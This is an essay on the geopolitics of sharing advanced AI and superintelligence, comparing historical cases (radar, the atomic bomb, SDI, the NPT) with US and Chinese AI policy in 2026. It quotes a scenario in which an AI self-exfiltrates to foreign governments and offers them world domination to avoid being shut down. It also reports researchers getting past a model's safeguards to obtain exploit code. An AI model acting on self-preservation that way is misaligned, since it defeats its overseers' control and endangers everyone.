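Developers may also have a less selfish reason to withhold technical knowledge, which is safety. Bostrom gives the example of a developer that has a working system but needs another six months to make it safe. If its competitors are less than six months behind, it must either skip the work or risk losing its lead to someone less careful. Publishing the code would worsen this problem by letting more developers catch up. Bostrom does think that openness about safety techniques is good if it doesn't reveal too much else, and that openness about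 code does less harm while superintelligence is still far off, since much of what developers publish early would have spread anyway. Tomasik points out that rivals who keep secrets from one another also make slower progress on AI's capabilities, so it is unclear whether their secrecy makes the world less safe overall.

### Whether a state could keep superintelligence from others

To keep a system to itself, a state must first control the company that built it. Harris and Harris report that the US government does not know enough about what American laboratories can do, and quote a former researcher who said officials were "not even allowed to talk to people at the labs". According to Grace's summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thinks governments might monitor or take over AI projects if they saw an intelligence explosion coming, but could fail to notice one. A company that the state does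 not control might sell versions of its system to customers everywhere. Grace notes that AI could then be more capable than all of humanity without giving any one group a strategic advantage, because different people would control the copies.

Spying is another problem for a state that wants to keep its lead. Harris and Harris consider all the leading American laboratories "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", and insiders told them that other states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. They cite a former Google engineer who passed trade secrets about AI to Chinese firms, and Chinese hackers who obtained a Microsoft key that opened encrypted customer data. They write that until the laboratories are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose". In their worst case, an American company gets close to superintelligence, and China steals what it needs, sabotages the company and finishes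 the work itself. Aschenbrenner thinks a spy could pass on the most important algorithmic ideas in a one-hour call.

The insiders' claims about stolen weights are hard to check. Harris and Harris rely heavily on anonymous interviews, argue for much tighter security, and acknowledge that most laboratories have improved theirs somewhat since early 2024. In September 2026 Western experts still put China's models around six months behind America's, whereas one would expect them to be equally good if China could steal everything and use it fully. China may be stealing less than Harris and Harris believe, or it may lack the chips to use all of what it steals. Either way, the leading state could not safely assume that it would keep its secrets.

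Distillation gives followers a legal or semi-legal way to get some of the same knowledge. A state could prevent this by keeping its strongest model entirely internal, but it would then give up the income and influence that come from selling access, and spies could still try to steal the model.

Hiding the whole effort would be harder. Brundage notes that training the most advanced AI takes large clusters of chips, which use a lot of energy and come from a few manufacturers. Governments and companies can therefore estimate how much computing power their rivals have. They can't easily see how it is used, because a country can run a data centre in another country, and nobody can tell from outside whether a cluster is being used to design drugs or weapons. A rival would probably know that a state was building something big, but not necessarily that it had succeeded.

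Public rankings also don't show how far ahead a state is, because they compare only models that companies have released, and the leading laboratories have stronger unreleased ones. If the best public models are six months apart, the gap between the best internal ones could be larger or smaller. According to Harris and Harris, the Chinese government may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the American government does.

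Leads in technology rarely last long. In the historical examples that Grace takes from *Superintelligence*, the leading project was ahead by a few months to a few years. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the book that PRIO's reviewer discusses, Mark Leonard predicts that AI "will get commodified, erasing any first-mover advantage", while the editor, Hal Brands, calls American advantage the foundation of stability. If Leonard is right, a state's rivals would soon have its methods even if it kept them secret.

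Faster progress could make a short lead much more valuable. Suppose two states are six months apart and the amount of AI research each can do grows at the same rate. If it doubles every year, the leader can do about 1.4 times as much as its rival. If it doubles every three months, the leader can do 4 times as much, and if it doubles every month, 64 times as much. Christiano doubts that a single company could pull so far ahead, because a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. This objection is weaker when the leader is a state, because a country that produced a quarter of the world's output could match everyone else combined by tripling its own output.

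Finally, a state that cannot control its superintelligence cannot keep it to itself. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) lists loss of control among the dangers of a race for decisive military advantage, along with war between great powers and concentration of power. Harris and Harris want America to control superintelligence but admit that this may be impossible. Rendall and colleagues quote a scenario in which an AI, to avoid being shut down, sends copies of its source code to foreign governments, with engineering instructions and a promise to help them dominate the world. Those governments would then have the AI even though no spy had stolen it and no official had decided to share it.

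### Three months, three years and an unassailable lead

Suppose a state has a superintelligence it can control, and its main rival has nuclear weapons and its own AI programme. The table shows what the state might plausibly share with the rival depending on the length of its lead, assuming its values and fears stay the same.

| | Three-month lead | Three-year lead | Unassailable lead |
|---|---|---|---|
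| Technical knowledge | Almost none | None | Little, and not the weights |
| Access | Older or weaker models | Limited, and easy to withdraw | Wide, with dangerous uses blocked |
| Benefits | Ordinary sales | Generous, in return for restraint | As much as it likes, at little cost |
| Safety knowledge | As much as possible without revealing how to build the system | Some, mostly as part of a deal | Whatever the rival still needs |
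| A say in decisions | Some, if the rival gives the same in return | Consultation | Only what it chooses to give |

A state with a three-month lead has strong reasons to share safety knowledge, because its rival will soon have a superintelligence too, and an accident there could be a disaster for both. The state also can't stop for six months to work on safety unless the rival agrees to stop too, so it might trade some influence over its own programme for influence over the rival's. Aschenbrenner doubts that such a deal would hold, because each side would be tempted to break it and race ahead. The state would guard its methods even though the rival might soon discover them, since three months could matter a great deal if progress was fast enough.

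A state would probably guard its technical knowledge most closely if it had a three-year lead. Such a lead would be worth a lot, and one successful theft could wipe out most of it. The state might also use the time to try to make its lead permanent. But it would also have time to pause for safety, and it would have a lot to offer a rival that agreed not to build its own system. Aschenbrenner proposes sharing the peaceful benefits with China in roughly this situation, with a lead of about two years.

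If the lead is unassailable, the rival can do little harm with medicines, income or most kinds of access, so the state no longer has much reason to withhold them out of fear. It would still keep the weights, because giving them away might be the only thing that could put its lead at risk. But the state would also no longer need anything from its rival, so it could share a great deal or nothing, depending on its goodwill. If it had promised during the three-month stage to share the benefits later, the rival would find it hard to enforce that promise.

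### What the argument rules out

The argument is a good reason for a state not to share the weights of its strongest system, or the methods for building it, with a hostile rival while the rival could use them to catch up. It also rules out unlimited access to that system, since the rival could use the system's answers to train its own model or design weapons. It still allows limited access, which the state can end if the rival abuses it.

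The argument also doesn't rule out sharing benefits, safety knowledge or a say in decisions. Most benefits give a rival little military power, and a leader has selfish reasons to prevent accidents in its rival's laboratories. Letting a rival influence decisions would limit the leader's freedom, but the rival wouldn't learn how to build anything. A leader might still refuse to share all three out of spite, indifference or a strong concern for relative gains, but the five premises contain no reason for it to refuse.

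The argument doesn't rule out any of the five kinds of sharing with allies, because it applies only when the leading state expects the recipient to use superintelligence against it. The leading state could still decide that an ally was too careless to trust with the weights, but it would have to judge each ally separately.

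## Whether leading states share with their allies

The case for keeping superintelligence secret depends on fear of what the recipient would do with it, so the case should be weakest between allies. Yet leading states have sometimes shared important technology with close allies and sometimes refused. In 1940 Britain gave the United States its best radar. In 1946 the United States stopped sharing nuclear knowledge with Britain, and in 1958 it started again. In June 2026 the United States barred all foreign nationals, including the British, from two American AI models, but it lifted much of the ban within three weeks.

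### Radar in 1940

In September 1940, when Britain expected a German invasion and the United States was neutral, a mission led by the scientist Henry Tizard brought many of Britain's military secrets to Washington. The most valuable was the cavity magnetron, which John Randall and Harry Boot had built at Birmingham University in February. It produced powerful radio waves about 10 centimetres long, short enough for a radar set that could fit inside a night fighter or detect a surfaced submarine. The Americans had developed radar independently and wanted shorter wavelengths, but the magnetron gave roughly a thousand times the power of their best device. The mission also described Frank Whittle's jet engine, a fuse that set off a shell when it came near an aircraft, and early work on an atomic bomb.

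Neither Britain nor the United States shared everything. Britain waited until early 1941 to begin telling American codebreakers that it could read messages from Germany's Enigma cipher machines. The United States would not release its Norden bombsight to Britain.

Winston Churchill, the prime minister, had hesitated to send the mission. In July he wrote that he was in no hurry to give away secrets while America was so far from entering the war, and that he expected anything the American armed forces received to reach Berlin quickly. Tizard thought Britain would get more by giving first and asking afterwards. The government eventually agreed to hand over the secrets without first settling what it would get in return.

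Britain shared the magnetron with the United States because it had too few factories and engineers to make the most of it, and because it hoped to draw the United States closer to the war. Bell Telephone Laboratories was soon making copies. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened a Radiation Laboratory, which grew to nearly 4,000 people and, by the usual estimate, designed about half of the radar used in the Second World War. Britain lost its lead in short-wave radar, but the Allies got far more radar than Britain could have built alone.

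### The atomic bomb, 1941–1958

Britain was also ahead in early research on the atomic bomb. In July 1941 a British committee concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and its report helped persuade the Americans to take the idea seriously. When President Roosevelt proposed working together that October, the British were slow to respond, partly because they thought they were ahead and doubted American security. By the following summer the Americans had overtaken them. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was a "dwindling asset" and advised merging the two countries' projects while Britain still had something to offer.

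In January 1943 the Americans restricted what they told Britain about the atomic bomb to information it could use during the war. They suspected that Britain wanted the rest for its post-war industry, and they grew more suspicious because Wallace Akers, who ran the British project, came from the chemical company ICI. Churchill appealed to Roosevelt, and they signed the Quebec Agreement that August. They agreed that neither country would use the bomb against the other, and that neither would use it against anyone else or pass on information about it without the other's consent. In return, Britain let the president decide what commercial benefits it should have after the war.

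Britain therefore got a say in decisions as well as technical knowledge. About two dozen scientists from the British mission worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, though the Americans largely kept the British out of the plants that made plutonium. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full cooperation after the war. The agreement was so secret that American officials couldn't find their copy when Roosevelt died.

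The McMahon Act of August 1946 ended the cooperation by forbidding the US government to share information about nuclear weapons with any foreign country. Most members of Congress didn't know about the wartime promises, and Senator Brien McMahon later told Churchill that the law would have been different if he had known. Congress also wanted to protect the American monopoly, at least until there was a system of international control like the one the United States proposed that year in the Baruch Plan. Its resolve strengthened after British police arrested Alan Nunn May in March 1946 for passing secrets to the Soviet Union. May was a British physicist who had worked on the project in Canada.

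The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, and tested it off the coast of Australia in October 1952. William Penney, who led the design, had worked at Los Alamos, and the United States could not take back much of what the British had already learned. In 1948 Britain gave up its right to be consulted about American use of the bomb in exchange for limited technical information. Talks about fuller cooperation collapsed in 1950, when British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had gone to Los Alamos with the British mission and spied for the Soviet Union there.

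The McMahon Act did not keep the bomb from America's enemies. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, three years before Britain did.

By 1958 the United States had more reason to cooperate. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb a few weeks later. In July 1958 Congress allowed the government to share weapon designs with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons. Only Britain qualified, and the two countries signed a Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. Britain then built a version of an American warhead, and in the 1960s it bought Polaris missiles for its submarines. France tested a bomb in 1960 but got no comparable help for over a decade, partly because American officials doubted its security and its loyalty to the alliance.

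### The order of 12 June 2026

Before the American order, allies seemed likely to get more access to the best AI. In April Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it thought too dangerous to release generally because it was so good at finding software flaws. The project, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair the flaws before attackers found them. On 2 June Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, would join once they met its security requirements. The countries included Britain, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*, which cites the Financial Times.

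A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners and released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order it received on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it shut both models down for everyone. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, calls the order the first export control to target specific AI models.

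The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could do the same. The company had an interest in playing the problem down, but if it was right, the ban denied foreigners little they couldn't get elsewhere. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a broader fear within the administration that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern would misuse such systems.

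Neither reason had much to do with Britain. Its prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption at the G7 summit in France, according to *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), the conservative outlet Human Events' summary of a New York Post story. An unnamed American official called the idea "completely illogical" because an exemption would defeat the purpose of the restrictions. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reported Washington's answer as "zero chance". Anonymous officials may exaggerate, but Britain did not get the exemption.

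A government can have reason to refuse an ally it trusts. If it makes an exception for Britain, it will find it harder to refuse Canada or Japan. If 15 friendly countries each had a 5 percent chance of leaking a secret in a given year, independently of one another, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 54 percent. This is a much better argument against sharing weights or training methods than against sharing access, since an American company could have misused Fable 5 or let a rival train on its answers just as a British one could.

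The government first relaxed the ban for Americans. On 26 June it sent Anthropic a letter allowing it to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions. These included major companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). The same day, OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. It would offer the model only to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it had shared with the authorities. The administration was therefore also restricting what most Americans could use, so it is hard to see the June decisions purely as a choice to exclude allies.

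On 30 June the government lifted the controls on Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had spent two weeks ensuring its "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. The government ended the dispute with more influence over Anthropic's releases, and no ally gained anything similar.

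### When Mythos became available abroad

Accounts of Mythos's return differ, partly because several models share the name. On 1 July, Anthropic added a notice that access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was "now restored". According to the longer text beneath it, Fable 5 became available worldwide that day, but Mythos 5 had returned only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its other partners, including those abroad.

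Later reports support the longer text. On 14 July, Seers's *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* reported that British banks still could not use Mythos. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it again limited the model to US organisations and said it hoped to reach international partners later. The 1 July date is therefore correct for Fable 5 but not for Mythos 5. Reports that allied organisations had access to "Mythos" before then probably refer to Mythos Preview, which the June order did not cover.

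Foreign users probably gained some indirect use of Mythos 5 on 21 August. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that customers on its Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their software and suggest repairs. They would receive its findings but could not give it other instructions. The announcement did not restrict this by nationality. None of these accounts shows a foreign organisation regaining direct access to Mythos 5.

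### What allies can use in late 2026

People in allied countries can use the leading American models that are on general sale, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners. Some allied companies can also use specialised models. OpenAI gave nine major British banks access to its security model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, while they could not get Mythos, according to FStech's *UK banks gain access to OpenAI cybersecurity tool*.

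The most powerful cybersecurity models are harder to get. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model as available to vetted organisations through verification programmes. Approved foreign companies may therefore be able to use it, but it is unclear how many do.

Britain also has access that ordinary customers lack, because its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests American models before their release. Companies take part voluntarily, and the tests give Britain safety knowledge and early warning of what the models can do. The institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. But Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, noted that Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1, the first time it had bypassed the institute.

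*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the United States wanted to make its own systems secure before sharing the models with partners. The request left Britain in a weaker position than in the spring, even though nobody had accused it of leaking anything.

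In October the administration changed its mind, and developers may again give the institute early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) attributes the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Both accounts rely on the Telegraph newspaper. Britain's early access now depends on whether the companies will provide it and the White House will let them.

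The United States has not given allied governments the weights of its leading closed models or a formal say in how companies develop them. Even its closest ally is getting rather little compared with the military technology Britain shared with the United States in 1940 or the nuclear weapons information the United States agreed to share with Britain in 1958.

### Why leaders shared or refused

The table compares four decisions. In 1940 Britain was the leader and the United States the recipient, while in the others the roles were reversed.

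| | Radar, 1940 | Bomb, 1946 | Bomb, 1958 | AI models, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's need for the ally | Very high | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Fear of leaks | High at first | High | Lower | High |
| Commercial interest | Minor | Some reason to withhold | Minor | Strong reason to share |
| Ally's ability to build its own | Strong | Moderate, given several years | Proven | Weak at the frontier |
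| Decision | Technical knowledge shared | Cooperation ended | Weapon designs shared | Access cut off, then partly restored |

How much each government needed its ally seems to explain the decisions best. Churchill feared leaks in 1940 but shared anyway because Britain could not wait. Congress was under no such pressure in 1946, since the United States had finished the bomb and the war was over. In 2026 Washington did not need British users for anything urgent, but it does depend on allies for hardware. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could ask for access to American AI in return, and a threat to stop supplies would be much harder to dismiss than Starmer's request.

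Fear of leaks was often reasonable. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union valuable information about the bomb, and he reached Los Alamos only because the Americans had let the British in. But Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, was also a Soviet spy, so excluding foreigners would not have kept the bomb secret. Excluding them would not keep AI models secret either. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the British institute, told the Guardian that the AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models, Butcher reports. If Irving is right, the weights are more likely to be stolen from American data centres than leaked by British customers who never receive them.

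Commercial interests discouraged sharing in 1943 and encouraged it in 2026. American officials restricted nuclear exchanges in 1943 partly because they didn't want to subsidise a British competitor. In 2026 the leading companies wanted foreign customers, and Anthropic complained that the government had recalled a product with hundreds of millions of users. Competition also made withholding any one model less effective, since banks without Mythos could turn to OpenAI. To exclude allies for long, an American government would have to restrain several companies, each of which would lose money by complying.

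An ally that can build a technology itself has less to gain from sharing but is more likely to be offered it. By 1958 Britain had the bomb despite American secrecy, and British scientists had ideas worth trading. Britain is not in that position in AI. Google DeepMind is based in London, but an American company owns it. The government adviser quoted by Seers concluded that Britain should develop its own AI capabilities. Allies could also run Chinese open-weight models, though China has discussed limiting foreign access too.

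Four decisions are a small sample, and all of them involve the same two countries. They also make it hard to separate the leading state's need for an ally's help from the ally's ability to build the technology itself, because an ally with that ability usually has more to offer. But they do show that friendship is not enough, since the United States refused to share with Britain in 1946 and 2026 even though it did not expect Britain to attack it.

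### How far the cases resemble superintelligence

Radar was an important weapon, but Britain could share it with the United States without giving the Americans new power over Britain. Sharing superintelligence could give the recipient that kind of power. But just as Britain was short of factories, a country that discovered how to build superintelligence might lack the chips to run it at scale, and might have to share its methods with someone who had them. China seems more likely than the United States to end up in that position, because it has strong researchers but far less computing power.

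The atomic bomb is a closer analogy to superintelligence in its military importance and in the appeal of a monopoly. But a bomb has no everyday uses, and a country that has the design can keep it forever. A leader in superintelligence could keep the system on its own servers and give allies access for everyday uses, which makes some sharing much easier than sharing the bomb was in 1946. But those allies would have less to rely on than Britain did, because the leader could cut off their access, while Britain kept what its scientists had learned at Los Alamos.

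The June order concerned the technology that may lead to superintelligence, which US companies were already selling abroad. But Fable 5 was far from giving the United States dominance over other countries. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, so the government was protecting a short lead at most. A lead in superintelligence could be worth far more. Officials might then make their decision before any release, when they would have no foreign customers to compensate and would face less pressure from companies to relent. They would probably restrict allies for longer than eighteen days.

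For allies, the greatest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is how much time they would have. After Congress cut Britain off, Britain took about six years to test a bomb and another six to persuade the Americans to resume sharing designs. It could wait that long because the American lead did not stop it from building a bomb. If AI were improving itself, an ally that lost access for even a few months might never catch up, and it would have little chance of regaining access by building its own system.

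## Whether leading states share with their rivals

A state can promise to share with its rival later, offer to share unconditionally, or offer to share in exchange for a concession. A promise is the easiest of these offers to make, but the rival will find it the hardest to believe.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles, some of them in space. The Soviet Union worried that a country with such defences could strike first and then stop its victim's remaining missiles. Reagan answered that the United States would share the system. He made this offer to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at their Geneva summit in 1985, but Gorbachev did not find it credible, according to the Nuclear Museum.

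Reagan tried again at Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 October 1986. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he proposed a treaty that would commit the United States to share the benefits of missile defence as both countries eliminated their ballistic missiles. He told Gorbachev that the United States wanted everyone to have the system and was not building it for superiority. Gorbachev replied that he could not take this seriously. He said the United States would not let the Soviet Union have oil-drilling equipment or even milk factories, and for it to give away high technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan said he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev doubted that Reagan knew what the project involved.

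Gorbachev's doubts were reasonable, because Reagan's own officials had not yet worked out how to share the defences. Reagan's national security adviser had described the difficulty in a secret memo that summer (Poindexter, in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*). Officials had studied a suggestion that the two countries jointly control the defences in space, and had rejected it because the Soviets might secretly get round the system or learn how to counter it. They were still looking for a better method, which would have to be consistent with the American technology transfer policy that kept much less sensitive equipment out of the Soviet Union.

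The summit nearly produced an agreement to eliminate all nuclear weapons within ten years. According to World History Commons' *President Reagan Answers Questions about the Iceland Summit*, it stalled when Gorbachev insisted that the United States limit its SDI research for at least that long. Reagan was probably sincere, since he kept making the offer and had his staff study it. But the defences were years away, Reagan would leave office in January 1989, and Gorbachev could not know what a later president would do.

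### Why a winner's promise is hard to believe

Vladimir Putin made a similar promise about AI in September 2017. He famously told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world (Meyer 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*). Less famously, he said that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would be ready to share its knowledge of AI as it shared nuclear technology, according to the Chinese state broadcaster (CGTN's *Putin*).

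Putin gave up very little by making the promise, because Russia was nowhere near leading in AI, and a country that is behind benefits if leaders are expected to share. The nuclear comparison also suggests only limited sharing, since Russia builds power stations for other countries but does not give them bomb designs.

Even a likely winner would have trouble making such a promise credible. In the earlier example, the winner of the race gets 10 and the loser gets −10, unless the winner gives up 3 points to raise the loser to +2. A leader would promise to do this if the promise persuaded its rival to stop racing. Once it has won, however, it gets 7 by keeping its word and 10 by breaking it. A state cannot bind itself to do something it will later prefer not to do, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

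Suppose the rival thinks the leader will keep its promise with probability q. If the rival stops racing, it expects

2q − 10(1 − q) = 12q − 10.

Each state expected −6 from a mutual race, so the rival should stop only if q is more than one in three. This assumes the leader can finish alone with no risk of disaster. If some risk remains, the rival needs to trust the leader more.

Most promises between states depend on more than trust. The two sides expect to deal with each other again, and a state that feels cheated can retaliate. A decisive strategic advantage would remove both safeguards, because the winner would no longer need the loser's cooperation or fear its retaliation. A winner with a smaller advantage would have more reason to keep its word.

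A winner might still share out of goodwill, but its rival has to guess in advance whether it will, and the best evidence is probably how the leader behaves now. Gorbachev doubted Reagan's offer to share missile defense technology because the United States would not even share equipment for milk factories. Today, a Chinese official might consider US limits on chip exports, and an American official might consider the models that Chinese companies give away.

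### China's open models

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't recall them, so rivals don't have to trust a promise to share. Chinese companies have released the weights of many of their best models, including DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, and their American rivals can download them like anyone else. The models they give away are no longer second-rate. In July, Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that GLM-5.2 ranked among the top three models in the world on leading tests.

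On 17 July China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks observers who took this as a commitment to open weights read too much into one line. Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and the phrase "open source and openness" dates from a 2017 Chinese plan that predates today's language models. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

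About a week before the speech, a Reuters story citing unnamed sources reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had discussed limiting foreigners' access to the most advanced models, both open and closed, with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026)). The officials also talked about treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence and controlling who could invest in AI start-ups. Two of the sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington, which had barred foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos in June, might use the model against China.

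China had shown other signs of becoming more protective. In April it had ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up founded in China. In May a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system for open-source AI. Developers would only have to register basic tools, but they would be barred from publishing the most sensitive frontier models or allowed to release them only within China.

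### What China decided

In draft rules published on 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those whose export China bans or restricts (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Companies had to start registering exports of these technologies immediately, and the public had until 15 November to comment on the draft. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

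The draft is much milder than the summer's discussions suggested. A ministry spokesperson told journalists that foreigners could keep using even restricted models through apps, websites and programming interfaces (*商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026)). Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export. Publishing AI technology as open source would also need a licence, but the company would get it automatically, almost as soon as it filed the form. Anything already public would be exempt.

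China would ban the export of AI that generates malicious code on its own, and restrict AI that helps find software flaws. A similar ability made American officials nervous about Mythos. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists bans on large models trained on the state's most sensitive data and on AI agents that serve defence or core government work.

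In *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, Stan (2026) reported more details from an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. The draft would cover large models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, models with more than two trillion parameters, and models whose abilities rank in the global top ten. According to the account, DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and could keep releasing open models and licensing them abroad.

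China has decided, at least for now, to keep its models open, but it has also created a way to close them. Each company now has to tell the government what it plans to export and to whom. The government issues export licences automatically, but it can start refusing them without writing a new law.

### Whether openness is a principle or a strategy

Releasing open models suits a country in China's position. Webster points out that these models have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, attracted talent and investment to start-ups, and undercut the prices of American companies. They also help companies cope with the shortage of chips. If a company doesn't have enough chips to serve millions of users while training its next model, it can let users run the current one on their own hardware. If China led in both models and chips, most of these advantages would be smaller, and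 it would have more to lose by giving its models away.

The October draft also looks more like strategy than principle. A threshold based on the global top ten measures how a model compares with its competitors, not how dangerous it is. The spokesperson said the ministries would take technologies off the list once they were no longer advanced. Chinese analysts explained the revision in the Global Times by saying that China used to rely on imported technology and now also exports its own. On this view, a country shares freely while it is catching up and becomes more careful once it has technology worth protecting.

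Self-interest may not fully explain China's decisions about sharing models. Chinese companies kept releasing weights after their models reached the top three, which a purely self-interested government might have stopped. If China later closes its models, it may be concerned about safety as well as staying ahead. Mark Witzke, a researcher quoted by Shen, suggests that as open models come to pose cyber and biological risks close to those of Mythos, China may decide, as the United States did, that they are too dangerous to release. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which motive mattered more, because a model usually becomes dangerous and commercially valuable at the same time.

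The models China has published so far are useful to everyone who downloads them, but they are weak evidence of what it would do with superintelligence, because China has not overtaken the United States. It would be stronger evidence if China kept publishing its best models after taking the lead.

The United States restricts Chinese companies' access to AI chips as well as their ownership of them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they could not import, and the rule is meant to stop this.

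China's draft, by contrast, leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models remotely. The difference probably reflects each country's strengths more than its generosity. The United States has far more computing power and guards it. China has strong models but too few chips, so it spreads the models and, in the same draft, makes it easier for its companies to build computing centres abroad. Each country shares mainly what it benefits from sharing. The two policies also interact, since open weights are of limited use to anyone who can't get the chips to run them.

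### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In a bargain, each side gives something up and gets something back, so neither has to be generous. The best-known bargain over a dangerous technology is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that nobody should transfer nuclear weapons to countries that didn't have them. But many of those countries, including some that could have built a bomb within a few years, would not accept a permanently inferior position without getting something in return.

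Under the final treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, members without nuclear weapons promised not to make or acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, all members had the right to use nuclear energy peacefully, and those with the technology agreed to help the others get it. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

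Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The treaty is only partly responsible, since American and Soviet protection also gave many allies less reason to build a bomb. People have also long disagreed about whether the exchange was wise. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that most scholars and officials want some system of non-proliferation but disagree about whether the one organised around the IAEA has done more harm than good. Critics worry that civilian technology can help a country build weapons. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

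The treaty's two main promises to countries without the bomb were access to civilian nuclear technology and work towards disarmament. Suppliers have shared civilian technology for decades, though after India's test most made their help conditional on non-proliferation commitments. But all five recognised nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons. One likely reason for the difference is that the exchange of civilian technology is easier to enforce. A supplier can stop sending fuel if the recipient cheats, and a recipient that gets nothing can leave the treaty at three months' notice and start a weapons programme. Countries without the bomb can do little to make the United States or Russia disarm, and threatening to build their own bombs would be very risky for them.

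### How sharing knowledge could prevent a race

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) use a mathematical model to ask whether a similar bargain could prevent a race in a technology such as AI. In each period of the model, a leader and a laggard each decide whether to do research. Research produces useful discoveries but sometimes causes accidents that harm both sides. One discovery will eventually be the breakthrough, which gives whoever makes it first a lasting advantage, but neither side knows in advance which one.

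Under the bargain, the laggard stops pursuing the breakthrough. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard an older discovery, so the laggard keeps advancing but stays the same distance behind. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts competing, both race. No court or world government has to enforce the bargain, because each side keeps its word to avoid a race.

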